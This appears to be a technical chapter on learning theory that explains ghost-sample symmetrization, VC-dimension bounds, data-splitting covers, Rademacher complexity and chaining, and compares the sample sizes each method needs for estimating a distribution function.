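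The split argument gives a much tighter bound for hypotheses that make no errors on S. Suppose such an h has true error above ε, with nε > 2. With probability at least 1/2, it makes at least nε/2 errors on the ghost sample. The pool then contains at least nε/2 errors, all of them in S′. The chance that a random split puts any l given points all in S′ is at most 2⁻ˡ. The failure probability is therefore at most 2 m_H(2n) 2^(−nε/2), with ε in the exponent in place of ε². For the class with d = 10 and n = 10,000, a hypothesis with no errors on the sample has a true error of at most 0.030 with 95% confidence, compared with 0.29 from the general bound.

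### What each premise does

The proof uses independence in two places. In step 2, the ghost examples must be independent of S and of each other. In step 3, all 2n examples must be exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of them is equally likely.

The first of these requirements is easy to meet even when the real data are dependent. *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) points out that symmetrization applies a concentration inequality only to the ghost sample. Since the ghost sample is imaginary, we can define it to be independent.

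Exchangeability is harder to do without. Suppose a faulty recorder draws one waiting time and writes it down n times. Step 2 still works, because S′ consists of n independent draws. But S is n copies of one number, so a random half of the pool does not have the same distribution as S, and step 3 fails. The conclusion also fails, because F̂ jumps from 0 to 1 at the recorded value. If X has a continuous distribution, the largest gap between F̂ and F is at least 1/2, however large n is. A VC bound for dependent data must therefore restrict the dependence or define the true error differently.

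The examples don't all need the same distribution, though. Suppose they are independent, each with its own distribution and a ghost partner drawn from that distribution, and replace the random split with n coin flips, each deciding whether to swap one pair. These swaps leave the joint distribution unchanged. For one list of losses, the difference between the two sample errors is then an average of n independent terms between −1 and 1, each with mean zero, so Hoeffding's inequality again gives exp(−nε²/8). The bound holds with the same constants if L(h) now means the true error averaged over the n distributions. Catoni's *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis bounds* also allows examples with different distributions, without using symmetrization. None of this helps a learner whose future examples come from other distributions, because each ghost example must have the same distribution as its partner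 in the actual sample.

Step 2 requires only that the loss have finite variance, because Chebyshev's inequality is enough there, but Step 3 requires the loss to be bounded. If the pool contains one loss of a million and all the others are near zero, then in every split the half that receives the large loss has an average higher by about a million divided by n. Heavy-tailed losses require other methods, such as the median-of-means estimator.

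Counting lists also requires finitely many possible predictions. A class that predicts real numbers can produce infinitely many lists of losses on the same pool. For classifiers that output scores, Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021), in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*, instead count the members of a cover, which is a finite set of representatives such that every hypothesis is close to at least one of them on the pool.

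Most presentations pass over a technical premise, measurability. "Some h in H has a gap of at least ε" is a union of events, one for each h. If H is uncountable, this union may not be an event, in which case probability theory assigns it no probability. Vapnik and Chervonenkis assume that the largest gap is a random variable. Devroye and colleagues warn that it isn't always one and that the condition needs checking for every class, although it holds in all their examples. The condition is easy to check for the CDF problem. Both F and F̂ are continuous from the right, so the largest gap over all real thresholds equals the largest gap over the rational thresholds, which are countable.

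### Classes that are too rich

The remaining premise is that the growth function grows more slowly than an exponential. If the VC dimension is infinite, m_H(2n) = 2²ⁿ for every n. The bound then exceeds 1 for every ε up to 1, so it gives no information.

The conclusion can fail as well. Vapnik and Chervonenkis give the example of the class of all open subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, which shatters any finite set of points. Let X be uniform on that interval and let the correct label always be 1. After seeing n examples, a learner surrounds each one with a short interval, choosing the intervals so that their total length is 0.001. It then predicts 1 inside the intervals and 0 elsewhere. For every n, the sample error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.999.

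The fraction of the sample in a set is a crude estimate of the set's probability, but no better estimator exists at this level of generality. Devroye and colleagues report a 1992 theorem of Devroye and Györfi that, for any method of estimating the probabilities of all measurable sets from data, there is a distribution on which, almost surely, the method's worst error exceeds 1/4 at every sample size.

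For some distributions, the largest gap shrinks to zero even when the VC dimension is infinite. If X takes only ten values, even the class of all sets has at most 1,024 distinguishable members, so the finite-class bound covers it. Vapnik and Chervonenkis show that the largest gap shrinks to zero in probability if and only if the expected logarithm of the number of labelings that H produces on n random draws, divided by n, tends to zero. For open sets and a uniform X, the class produces all 2ⁿ labelings with probability one, so this ratio stays constant. Devroye and colleagues add a more visual criterion due to Michel Talagrand. The gap fails to shrink to zero if and only if some region of positive probability exists in which the class, with probability one, shatters all the sample points that land there.

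A finite VC dimension is necessary if the guarantee has to hold for every distribution with the same n. For every n, a class with infinite VC dimension shatters some set of 2n points. A uniform distribution on those points, with a random label for each, reproduces the birthday problem, and a rule that fits the sample perfectly typically has a true error of about 0.30.

### A larger ghost sample

The ghost sample is imagined, so making it larger requires no extra data. A larger ghost sample estimates L(h*) more precisely, so step 2 can reduce ε by less than half. It also makes up most of the pool, so the pool average lies close to the ghost average rather than midway between the ghost and sample averages. The larger pool has more labelings, but the logarithm of their number grows slowly for a class of finite VC dimension.

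Devroye (1982), in *Bounds for the uniform deviation of empirical measures*, has a bound with m_H(n²) in place of m_H(2n) and with the exponent 2nε², the same as in Hoeffding's inequality for a single hypothesis. Devroye and colleagues state it with an explicit constant:

P( some h in H has |L(h) − L̂(h,S)| > ε ) ≤ 4 exp(4ε + 4ε²) · m_H(n²) · exp(−2nε²).

We can recover this constant by running the three steps with a ghost sample of n² − n examples, so the pool has n² examples.

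1. In step 2, give away 1/n instead of ε/2. By Chebyshev's inequality, the ghost error of h* misses L(h*) by more than 1/n with probability at most n²/(4(n² − n)), which is at most 1/2 for n ≥ 2. The factor of 2 in front therefore stays the same, and the two sample errors differ by more than ε − 1/n.
2. S makes up only a fraction 1/n of the pool. Its error differs from the pool average by (1 − 1/n) times that difference, which is at least ε − (1 + ε)/n.
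3. For one labeling, the two-sided Hoeffding inequality for draws without replacement gives 2 exp(−2n(ε − (1+ε)/n)²). Expanding the square shows that this is at most 2 exp(4ε + 4ε²) exp(−2nε²).
4. The union bound over m_H(n²) labelings and the factor of 2 from step 2 complete the formula.

For the CDF problem, m_H(n²) = n² + 1 and the constant is 4 exp(0.44) ≈ 6.2. The smallest sufficient n falls from 11,544 to 924. At n = 924, the logarithm of the growth function is 13.7, compared with 7.5 for a pool of 2n, but the exponent is 16 times as large. For the class with d = 10 and n = 10,000, the width drops from 0.29 to 0.097.

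A ghost sample of size n² − n simplifies the algebra but isn't the best choice. If we use a ghost sample 60 times the size of S for the CDF problem, and allow a loss of 0.003 in step 2, about 840 examples are enough. *A uniform bound for the deviation of empirical distribution functions* (Devroye, 1977) gives a bound made specifically for distribution functions. For a single variable it is 2e²(2n)exp(−2nε²), and 643 examples are enough.

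Most of the sixteenfold gain in the exponent is available without enlarging the ghost sample. Giving up half of ε in step 2 reduces the exponent by a factor of 4. Hoeffding's inequality for draws without replacement reduces it by roughly another factor of 2 when S is half the pool, because the inequality ignores what fraction of the pool is drawn. Only the last factor of 2 comes from the noise in a ghost sample of size n. Using a pool of size n² roughly doubles the logarithm of the growth function, which cancels that last factor.

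Leboeuf and colleagues quote a later bound of Vapnik's that keeps the ghost sample at n and has a width of √( ln(4 m_H(2n)/δ) / n ) + 1/n. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the width is 0.102, only slightly more than the 0.097 from the bound with a pool of n², which does cover both directions.

Leboeuf and colleagues let the ghost sample be any size and remove most of the other slack. In step 2 they use the fact that a binomial variable has a probability above 1/4 of reaching its mean, unless the mean is very small. This keeps all of ε but multiplies the bound by 4 instead of 2. In step 3 they replace Hoeffding's inequality with exact probabilities for draws without replacement. For sample errors below about 10%, the best ghost sample is then around four times as large as S, though for some settings it is nearly 100 times as large. Across 880 combinations of settings, choosing the best size instead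 of n tightened the bound by 8–10%.

Using the exact probabilities matters more. With n = 2,000, d = 50, δ = 0.05 and no errors on the sample, the bound on the true error that uses them is 0.165, while Vapnik's is 0.370. An analyst must fix the size of the ghost sample before the data arrive, just like the shares of δ in the Occam's razor bound, so they can tune it to the expected number of errors but not the observed number.

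## Splitting the data for real: building a finite cover on one part and testing it on the other

The ghost sample reduces an infinite class to a finite list only inside a proof, but a learner can build an actual list by splitting its data. It uses one part of the data to group hypotheses that agree on every point in that part, keeps one hypothesis from each group, and measures the errors of the kept hypotheses on the other part. The second part had no influence on which hypotheses were kept, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply to them as they do to any finite class.

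### The construction

Let S₁ be the first part, with n₁ examples, and S₂ the second, with n₂. All the examples are independent draws from one distribution.

1. Put two hypotheses in the same group if they make the same prediction on every input in S₁. There are at most m_H(n₁) groups, where m_H is the growth function.
2. Keep one hypothesis from each group, using any rule that ignores S₂. Write r(h) for the representative of h's group.
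3. Compute the sample error L̂(r,S₂) of every representative r.
4. For every h in H, use L̂(r(h),S₂) as the estimate of L(h).

The first two steps look only at inputs, so S₁ needs no labels.

The estimate can be wrong for two reasons. The representative may have a different true error from h, and the test may mismeasure the representative:

|L(h) − L̂(r(h),S₂)| ≤ |L(h) − L(r(h))| + |L(r(h)) − L̂(r(h),S₂)|.

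We allow ε₁ for the first term and ε₂ for the second, with ε₁ + ε₂ = ε, and divide the failure probability into δ₁ + δ₂ = δ in the same way. The second term is routine. Once S₁ is given, the representatives are a fixed list of at most m_H(n₁) hypotheses, and the two-sided finite-class bound holds for all of them if

n₂ ≥ ln(2m_H(n₁)/δ₂) / (2ε₂²).

### Why agreement on the first part carries over to new data

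The first term is harder to bound. The losses of h and r(h) can differ only on inputs where their predictions differ, and by at most 1, since the loss lies between 0 and 1. The gap between their true errors is therefore at most the probability of this set of inputs, called the pair's disagreement set. By construction, the disagreement set contains no point of S₁. So it is enough to show that, with probability at least 1−δ₁, S₁ has a point in every disagreement set whose probability exceeds ε₁. A set of points with this property is called an ε₁-net.

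For one pair of hypotheses fixed in advance this is easy, since n₁ draws all miss a set of probability above ε₁ with probability at most (1−ε₁)^n₁. But r(h) depends on S₁, and h can be any member of H, so we need the property for all pairs at once. This is a simultaneous bound again, and the ghost-sample argument supplies it. Treat each disagreement set as a rule that makes an error on the points inside it. On a pool of 2n₁ points, two hypotheses' labelings determine where they disagree, so the disagreement sets pick out at most m_H(2n₁)² different subsets of the pool. The bound for rules with no errors on the sample then limits the failure probability to

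2 m_H(2n₁)² · 2^(−n₁ε₁/2), provided that n₁ε₁ > 2.

So the construction still needs a simultaneous bound, but an easier one. The bound only has to show that S₁ is unlikely to miss any of the relevant sets whose probability exceeds ε₁. That takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε₁, up to logarithms, while estimating a frequency to within ε takes a number proportional to 1/ε².

### How large the two parts must be

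A common form of Sauer's lemma bounds m_H(n) by (en/d)ᵈ when n is at least d. In the condition on n₁, the logarithm of the growth function then increases only like 2d ln n₁, while the exponent increases in proportion to n₁. Solving for n₁ gives a first part of order

(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε.

The logarithm of the number of representatives is at most d ln(en₁/d), which is of order d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) for an n₁ of this size. The second part is therefore of order

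(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The two expressions differ by a factor of ε, so an efficient split is very unequal when ε is small. With d = 10, δ = 0.05, and both ε and δ divided evenly, the formulas above require about 10,200 inputs for the cover and 16,700 labeled examples for the test when ε = 0.1. At this value, the constants in the net argument offset most of the difference. For ε = 0.01, the requirements are about 132,000 and 2.2 million, so the cover takes only 6% of the data.

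The total of 26,900 for ε = 0.1 falls between the two ghost-sample bounds. With the same form of Sauer's lemma, Vapnik and Chervonenkis's two-sided bound requires about 90,000 examples, and the bound with a pool of n² requires about 8,700.

### The CDF problem

To build the cover for thresholds, we sort the n₁ observations in S₁. They divide the real line into n₁ + 1 intervals, and thresholds in the same interval form a group. We can represent each threshold t by the largest observation at or below it. If t is below all the observations, we can represent it by one fixed number below them all.

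Split the tolerance of 0.1 into 0.05 and 0.05, and the failure probability into 0.025 and 0.025. The disagreement set of two thresholds is the interval between them, so we need every interval that S₁ misses to have probability at most 0.05. The problem is simple enough to do this without a ghost sample:

1. Cut the distribution of X into 40 consecutive blocks of probability 0.025 each. (If X has no density, make the cuts on a uniform variable that generates X.)
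2. An interval of probability 0.05 or more contains at least one whole block, wherever it starts.
3. A given block contains no observation with probability 0.975^n₁. By the union bound, some block is empty with probability at most 40 · 0.975^n₁, which is below 0.025 once n₁ = 292.

The blocks are fixed before the data arrive, as the union bound requires, so it doesn't matter that the analyst doesn't know where they are.

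With 292 observations there are 293 representatives. Testing each of them to within 0.05 takes

n₂ = ln(2 · 293/0.025) / (2 · 0.05²) ≈ 2,012.4,

so 2,013 observations suffice, and the total is 2,305. This is a fifth of the 11,544 from Vapnik and Chervonenkis's bound and two and a half times the 924 from the bound with a pool of n².

Dividing the tolerance evenly is convenient, but because n₂ depends on the square of its tolerance, we need fewer observations if the test gets a larger share. With 0.025 for the cover and 0.075 for the test, the sizes are 642 and 965, a total of 1,607. We can also drop the blocks and use the exact chance that a given gap between neighboring observations has probability above x, which is (1−x)^n₁ for a continuous distribution. A union bound over the n₁ + 1 gaps then reduces the total to 1,299. That is still more than 924, partly because the observations in S₁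 never enter any average.

### Changing the estimator

We can test the representatives on the second part of the data with any method that estimates the error of a hypothesis fixed in advance, as long as the method's failure probability is still small when multiplied by the number of representatives. The method need not use Hoeffding's inequality or even the sample average.

Kevin Buescher and P. R. Kumar developed the idea in the 1990s as a theory of "simultaneous estimation", which means estimating every hypothesis's error from one sample by whatever method works. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had asked when the sample average does this. Buescher and Kumar (1996), in *Learning by canonical smooth estimation. I. Simultaneous estimation*, characterized the problems that a "smooth" estimator can solve. Roughly, an estimator is smooth if it gives similar estimates for hypotheses that almost agree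 on the sample inputs, as Campi and Kumar (1996) explain in *Learning Dynamical Systems in a Stationary Environment*. They add that the sample average is smooth, but in many cases it fails and another smooth estimator succeeds.

For example, let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the correct label always be 0. For every finite set of points, H contains the rule that predicts 1 on that set and 0 elsewhere. All these rules have a true error of 0. But for any sample, the rule that predicts 1 on exactly the sampled points has a sample error of 1, so the largest gap between true and sample error is 1 for every n. The cover construction still works for this class. Any two of the rules disagree only on a finite set, which has probability zero, so the first part of the data needs only one input. This gives two representatives, chosen before S₂ is drawn, and with probability one neither makes an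 error on S₂.

The example depends on knowing that X has a continuous distribution. If the distribution can be anything, simultaneous estimation is possible exactly when the VC dimension is finite, as Buescher and Kumar (1991) showed in *Simultaneous Learning of Concepts and Simultaneous Estimation of Probabilities*. So the construction can go beyond finite VC dimension only when something is known about the distribution. Their 1996 paper *Learning by canonical smooth estimation. II. Learning and choice of model complexity* compares their learner with the usual one, which minimizes sample error. For a broad class of problems, their learner works in every case where the usual one does and in some where it doesn't, and the two need comparable numbers of examples.

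Campi and Kumar used this freedom for data that are not independent. Their learner predicts the output of a dynamical system from its recent inputs, so successive observations are related. It builds a cover on an initial stretch of the record and tests the cover on the rest. They need a concentration inequality only for a single hypothesis, and they obtain it by assuming that the influence of the past fades. They keep the initial stretch short enough for the later data to test the whole cover reliably. Their guarantee is asymptotic, and convergence may be much slower for some systems than for others.

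A better estimator on S₂ does not reduce the first term of the error, though. If losses are unbounded, two hypotheses that rarely disagree can still have very different true errors, because their losses may differ greatly when they do disagree. Suppose the squared difference of their losses has mean at most σ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gap between their true errors is at most σ√p, where p is the probability of disagreement. To keep this gap below ε, the net must hit disagreement sets of probability about (ε/σ)², so the size of the first part grows to order 1/ε², the same as the second.

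### Letting the data set the size of the cover

*Adaptive Model Selection Using Empirical Complexities* (Lugosi and Nobel, 1999) applied covers to a learner that chooses among a sequence of classes. A large class is more likely to contain a good rule, but that rule is harder to find. The usual remedy is to add a penalty based on the class's VC dimension, or a similar worst-case measure, to its sample error. Lugosi and Nobel wanted a penalty that reflects how hard the class is on the actual distribution of the data.

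They split the data into equal halves. On the first half they also group hypotheses that differ a little: a representative may stand for any hypothesis whose losses differ from its own by at most r on average. A larger r means fewer representatives but poorer ones. For each class, they choose r so that it roughly matches the error of testing a cover of that radius, and they then build the smallest cover with this r. On the second half they find the best representative of each class and add to its sample error the penalty

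√( (ln Nₖ + 2 ln k) / n ),

where Nₖ is the size of the k-th class's cover and n is the total number of examples. The rule with the lowest sum wins. The formula is essentially the Occam's razor bound for n/2 test examples, with a share of about 1/k² for the k-th class, divided equally among its representatives. The shares depend only on the first half of the data, as the bound requires.

Lugosi and Nobel bounded how far the chosen rule's expected error exceeds the lowest error that any rule could achieve. For each class k, the bound adds three terms: the class's shortfall (the lowest error within the class minus the lowest possible), 13.66 times a radius that measures the class's difficulty on the actual distribution, and 5.2√(ln k/n). The excess is at most the smallest of these sums, so the learner does nearly as well as if it had been told which class to use. The constants are large, which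 makes the theorem much more informative about rates than about the sample sizes a practitioner would need. For classes of VC dimension Vₖ, the radius term becomes 55√(Vₖ ln n/n), and even with Vₖ = 1 it stays above 1 until n reaches about 31,000.

The benefit is largest for classes that are too rich in the worst case but manageable under the actual distribution. One of Lugosi and Nobel's examples is the class of rules that predict 1 on a union of at most k convex regions. For every k, the VC dimension is infinite, because convex regions can pick out any subset of points on a circle, so a penalty based on it would be infinite too. But if X has a density, sample points rarely fall in such an arrangement, and the logarithm of the expected number of labelings grows more slowly than n. Lugosi and Nobel showed that their learner's error then converges to the lowest achievable when k can be any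 whole number.

Their equal split differs from the unequal one derived above, but testing on half of the data instead of nearly all of it widens the test's error by a factor of at most √2.

### Covering only the best hypothesis

To find a good rule, a learner needs the list of representatives to include one close to h*, the hypothesis in H with the lowest true error, but it doesn't need an estimate for every member of H. Since h* doesn't depend on the sample, a guarantee for one fixed hypothesis is enough on the first part of the data too.

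*Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2021) builds a general reduction on this observation. It converts any learning algorithm that works in the "realizable" case, where some hypothesis in H labels every example correctly, into one that works without that assumption (the "agnostic" case). The new learner runs the original algorithm on every labeling that H can produce on a set of unlabeled inputs, then keeps the output with the fewest errors on a separate labeled sample.

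The proof takes a few lines:

1. One of the labelings it tries is the one that h* would produce. On that labeling the given algorithm is in the realizable case, so with probability at least 1−δ/2 it outputs some h′ that disagrees with h* on at most ε/2 of new inputs. Nobody knows which run this is.
2. The true error of h′ is then at most L(h*) + ε/2.
3. There are finitely many outputs, so by the union bound a large enough labeled sample measures all of them to within ε/4, with probability at least 1−δ/2.
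4. The sample error of h′ is at most L(h*) + 3ε/4. The output that the learner keeps does at least as well on the sample, so its true error is at most L(h*) + ε.

If the given algorithm needs n(ε,δ) examples, the new one needs n(ε/2,δ/2) unlabeled inputs. It also needs a labeled sample of order (n(ε/2,δ/2) + log(1/δ))/ε², because n inputs have at most 2ⁿ labelings. For a class of VC dimension d, a labeled sample of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough, the same as before.

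The reduction does not use a simultaneous bound over H. Classical proofs that realizable learning implies agnostic learning rely on such a bound, so they fail for problems that don't have one. The reduction still works for these problems, for instance when the inputs come from a restricted family of distributions. However, it gives the learner no reliable estimate for the rest of H, since on any given sample some hypotheses may have no representative nearby.

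Hopkins and colleagues show with an example that covering every rule in a class at once can take more data than covering any one of them. Let H contain, for each whole number i, the rule that predicts 1 only at i, and also the rule that always predicts 0. Let X be uniform on 50 numbers that the learner doesn't know, scattered over an enormous range, and let the tolerance ε be 0.01. The rule for one of these 50 numbers differs from every other rule in H with probability at least 0.02, so only the rule itself can represent it. To cover one particular rule with 95% confidence, the learner must see that rule's number, which takes 149 draws. To cover all of H, it must see all 50 numbers, which takes about 340. As ε shrinks, the ratio between the two sample sizes grows like log(1/ε). They prove this for covers whose members come from H, and conjecture that it holds for other covers too.

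### Where the inputs are cheap

Unlabeled inputs are often much easier to get than labeled ones. A hospital may have a large archive of scans and only a few that a specialist has read. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the 10,200 inputs for the cover could come from the archive, leaving 16,700 scans to label. (The CDF problem can't show this benefit, because its losses depend only on X and there are no labels to save.)

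Researchers in several fields arrived at this use of unlabeled data, as Hopkins and colleagues recount. Balcan and Blum used it in semi-supervised learning, which combines labeled and unlabeled data. Hanneke and Yang used it in active learning, where the learner chooses which labels to request and can request only those for points on which the representatives disagree. Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer used it for privacy when a small set of unlabeled records is public and the labeled records must stay confidential. They build the cover from the public records, then use the exponential mechanism, a randomized selection rule that favors low sample error, to pick a representative without revealing much about any single private record.

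These earlier methods all required a cover of the whole class. Hopkins and colleagues covered only the best hypothesis, which reduced the number of public records needed to order (d + log(1/δ))/ε. For fixed d and δ, this matches a lower bound of order 1/ε that Alon, Bassily and Moran had proved for classes that no fully private method can learn. The public records should come from the same distribution as the private ones, although the method tolerates some difference. This tolerance is important in practice because people who agree to share their data may well not be typical.

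### What the construction costs

The guarantee applies to L̂(r(h),S₂), not to the ordinary sample error of h. Two hypotheses that agree on S₁ receive the same estimate, even if one has a lower error on S₂. The construction therefore doesn't explain why minimizing the ordinary sample error over all the data should work, whereas a VC bound does.

Computation is a more serious obstacle. For d = 10 and 10,200 inputs, Sauer's lemma allows more than 10³³ representatives, too many for any computer to test. Lugosi and Nobel note that their estimate is infeasible to compute in general because finding the smallest cover is hard. Hopkins and colleagues point out that no implementation of their reduction could be efficient for every class unless P = NP, because finding a linear rule that fits perfectly labeled data is easy, while finding a nearly best one when none fits perfectly is NP-hard.

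Finding one representative is much easier than searching through all of them. Suppose the learner already has a rule h, trained by any method on any of the data, and wants to estimate its true error. It can fix in advance a deterministic program that finds a rule in H consistent with a given labeling. For linear rules, linear programming can do this. The learner runs the program on S₁ with h's predictions as the labels. The output is r(h), and one pass over S₂ gives the estimate. Since h may depend on S₂, the bound must still be wide enough to cover every representative the program could have returned.

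The last drawback is the factor log(1/ε) in the second part. It arises because the number of representatives increases as the tolerance of the cover shrinks, and the union bound adds the failure probabilities of neighboring representatives as if they were unrelated. The same factor appears in causal inference. *PAC-Causal Learnability* (Wei, Jha and Page, 2026) uses the size of a cover of the possible distributions to derive a general bound on the number of observations needed to estimate a causal effect. The paper applies the bound to a design that compares each patient's risk of an event during and outside periods of exposure to a drug or vaccine. The unknown effect is a single number in a bounded range, so the cover is a grid with spacing of order ε, and its size adds a term of log(1/ε). A direct analysis of the maximum-likelihood estimate removes the term. For classes of finite VC dimension,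 using covers at many scales instead of one also avoids the factor.

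## How tight simultaneous bounds can be made

For a class of VC dimension d, the ghost-sample bound and the real split both require on the order of (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. A more careful use of the union bound removes the factor log(1/ε).

### Where the logarithm comes from

The ghost-sample proof lists every labeling the class can produce on a pool of at least about d/ε² points, and the logarithm of the number of labelings is about 2d ln(1/ε). A cover gives a shorter list, but its length still grows like (1/ε)ᵈ. In both cases, the union bound adds a separate probability of a full-sized deviation for each item on the list.

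Most of these chances overlap. Suppose the losses of g and h differ on only 1% of inputs. The difference between their sample errors then has a standard deviation of at most 0.1/√n, while the standard deviation of each sample error alone can be as large as 0.5/√n. So if g's sample error is accurate, h's is probably not far off.

Chaining, a method of Richard Dudley's, makes use of this. It approximates h by h₁ from a coarse cover, then by h₂ from a finer one, and so on, and writes the sample error as a sum:

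L̂(h,S) = L̂(h₁,S) + [L̂(h₂,S) − L̂(h₁,S)] + [L̂(h₃,S) − L̂(h₂,S)] + …

The union bound now applies to each bracket separately. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) outlines this version of the argument. If neighboring covers have N and N′ members, there are at most N·N′ pairs to consider. Finer covers have more members, but the differences between neighbors shrink much faster than the logarithm of the number of pairs grows.

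Hoeffding's inequality in its usual form can't take advantage of the small differences, because it uses only the range of a variable, and the difference between two losses still ranges from −1 to 1 even if it is almost always zero. Most proofs get around this with random signs.

### Random signs and a single confidence term

Keep the sample S fixed and toss a fair coin for each example, so that σᵢ is +1 or −1. Write ℓᵢ(h) for the loss of h on the i-th example. The Rademacher complexity of H on S is

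Rad(H,S) = the mean, over all sign patterns, of the largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢℓᵢ(h) for h in H.

Empirical Rademacher complexity measures how well the losses in the class can correlate with random ±1 signs on the sample S. For a single hypothesis it is 0. If H can produce every pattern of errors on S, it is 1/2, because some hypothesis errs exactly where the signs are positive, which is on half the points on average.

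Let R be the average of Rad(H,S) over samples. The expected size of the largest gap L(h) − L̂(h,S) is at most 2R, and the proof again uses a ghost sample S′:

1. L(h) is the mean of L̂(h,S′). Since the largest of several means is at most the mean of the largest, replacing L(h) with L̂(h,S′) can only increase the expected largest gap.
2. Swapping the i-th examples of S and S′ reverses the sign of one term in L̂(h,S′) − L̂(h,S) and leaves the joint distribution unchanged. We can therefore attach a random sign to each term.
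3. The largest value of a sum is at most the sum of the largest values. Splitting the expression into its S and S′ parts gives two terms with mean R each, hence the factor of 2.

A bound on the mean is not yet a bound with confidence 1−δ. McDiarmid's inequality closes the gap. It says that if replacing any one of n independent examples changes a quantity by at most 1/n, the quantity exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). The largest gap is such a quantity, because replacing one example moves every sample error by at most 1/n. So with probability at least 1−δ, every h in H satisfies

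L(h) ≤ L̂(h,S) + 2R + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The last term is Hoeffding's width for a single hypothesis fixed in advance. We apply δ once, to the largest gap, so we don't have to divide it among hypotheses or covers. The size of the class affects only R, an average that we can bound by any valid method.

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) checked this whole argument by computer in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*. An earlier computer-checked bound, by Bagnall and Stewart, covered only finite classes. For uncountable classes, the largest gap may not be a random variable, so the Lean proof needed conditions that ensure it is. Sonoda and colleagues show that it is a random variable if the losses are bounded and vary continuously with the hypothesis, some countable set of hypotheses comes arbitrarily close to all the others, and a mild topological condition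 holds. They could not find these conditions stated together in any textbook.

Rademacher complexity can also be small when the VC dimension is large. For example, linear functions with weight vectors of length at most W, on inputs of length at most B, have Rademacher complexity at most BW/√n, regardless of the number of features. The same bound holds after applying any loss that changes no faster than the prediction does.

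### A short chain

To bound R for a class of VC dimension d, we need to know how many hypotheses a cover must contain. Let two hypotheses be p apart if their losses differ on a fraction p of the sample. David Haussler proved that a set of hypotheses that are all at least p apart has at most

N(p) = e(d+1)(2e/p)ᵈ

members, a bound that *When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) also derives from the error rate of a learning algorithm. If we keep adding hypotheses to such a set until no more fit, every hypothesis in H is within p of a member, so the set is a cover. Its size doesn't depend on n, whereas the number of labelings of the sample does.

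We also need Massart's lemma. If each of M functions has root-mean-square at most r over the n sample points, the Rademacher complexity of the set is at most r√(2 ln M/n). The difference between two hypotheses that disagree on a fraction p of the sample has root-mean-square √p, so the lemma gives smaller bounds for differences between closer hypotheses.

With one cover, the bound is

Rad(H,S) ≤ p + √(ln N(p)/(2n)).

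Here r = 1/2, because we can subtract 1/2 from every loss without changing the complexity. The approximation error p must shrink roughly like 1/√n so that it does not dominate. Then ln N(p) grows like (d/2) ln n, which is the unwanted logarithm.

With three covers for d = 10, we can link each member of a finer cover to the nearest member of the next coarser one. A hypothesis h has a nearest member h₃ in the finest cover, h₃ is linked to some h₂ in the middle cover, and h₂ is linked to some h₁ in the coarsest. Each member of the finer cover has one link to the coarser one, so N(p) also bounds the number of links.

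| Cover: losses differ on at most | ln N(p) | Root-mean-square of the step | Cost, times √n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the sample | 66.4 | 0.5 | 5.76 |
| 0.01% | 112.4 | 0.1 | 1.50 |
| 0.0001% | 158.5 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

Each new cover is a hundred times finer. The second cover makes the step five times smaller and every later one makes it ten times smaller, while √(ln N) rises by less than a third each time. However many covers we add, their contributions sum to less than 7.5, so Rad(H,S) is below 7.5/√n for every n, with no logarithm.

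Chaining is useful mainly for finding the correct rate, since the numerical improvement is small even for large samples. With 10,000 examples, one well-chosen cover gives 0.066 and the chain above gives 0.073 (with its third cover left out). The two are about equal at a million examples, and the chain is 9% better at a hundred million. Even the better figure for 10,000 examples gives a total width of 2 · 0.066 + 0.012 ≈ 0.14, compared with 0.097 from the ghost sample of size n² − n.

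The usual statement replaces the sum over covers with an integral. In the form that Sonoda and colleagues checked, it is

Rad(H,S) ≤ 4α + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N₂(u)) du, with u running from α to c/2.

N₂(u) is the size of the smallest cover when we measure distance by root-mean-square difference, and c is the largest root-mean-square of any hypothesis's losses. We can stop the chain at any α below c/2.

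### The optimal rate

For general d, each step of the chain costs a multiple of √(d/n), and so does the whole chain. Adding McDiarmid's term and solving for n gives a sample complexity of order

(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

*Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to the combined work of Dudley, Haussler and Talagrand.

No proof can improve the order, because gaps that large do occur. Take d points that H shatters, let X be uniform on them, and let the correct label always be 0. By chance, some points appear in the sample less often than expected. Since H shatters the points, it contains the rule that predicts 1 on exactly these underrepresented points. The rule errs only on them, so its sample error is below its true error by about 0.4√(d/n) on a typical sample. A gap below ε therefore requires roughly 0.16d/ε² examples. The log(1/δ)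 term is necessary even for a single hypothesis. If the labels are fair coin tosses, the hypothesis's sample error differs from 1/2 by at least ε with probability about exp(−2nε²), apart from less important factors.

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is about 160 examples, while the argument with a ghost sample of size n² − n shows that 8,700 are enough. So the two bounds still differ by a factor of more than fifty, even though the right order is known.

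### The CDF problem by every method

For the CDF problem the constants are known almost exactly. The 1956 inequality of Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz had an unspecified constant in front. Birnbaum and McCarty conjectured its best value in 1958, and Pascal Massart proved it in 1990:

P( some t has |F̂(t) − F(t)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

This is Hoeffding's two-sided bound for one threshold, with the same constants. The table gives the number of observations each method needs for a gap of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence.

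| Method | Thresholds covered | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | one, fixed in advance | 185 |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz, Massart's constant | all | 185 |
| Devroye's 1977 bound for distribution functions | all | 643 |
| Random signs and McDiarmid's inequality | all | 873 |
| Ghost sample of size n² − n | all | 924 |
| Real split, tuned | all | 1,299 |
| Real split, tolerance divided evenly | all | 2,305 |
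| Ghost sample of size n | all | 11,544 |

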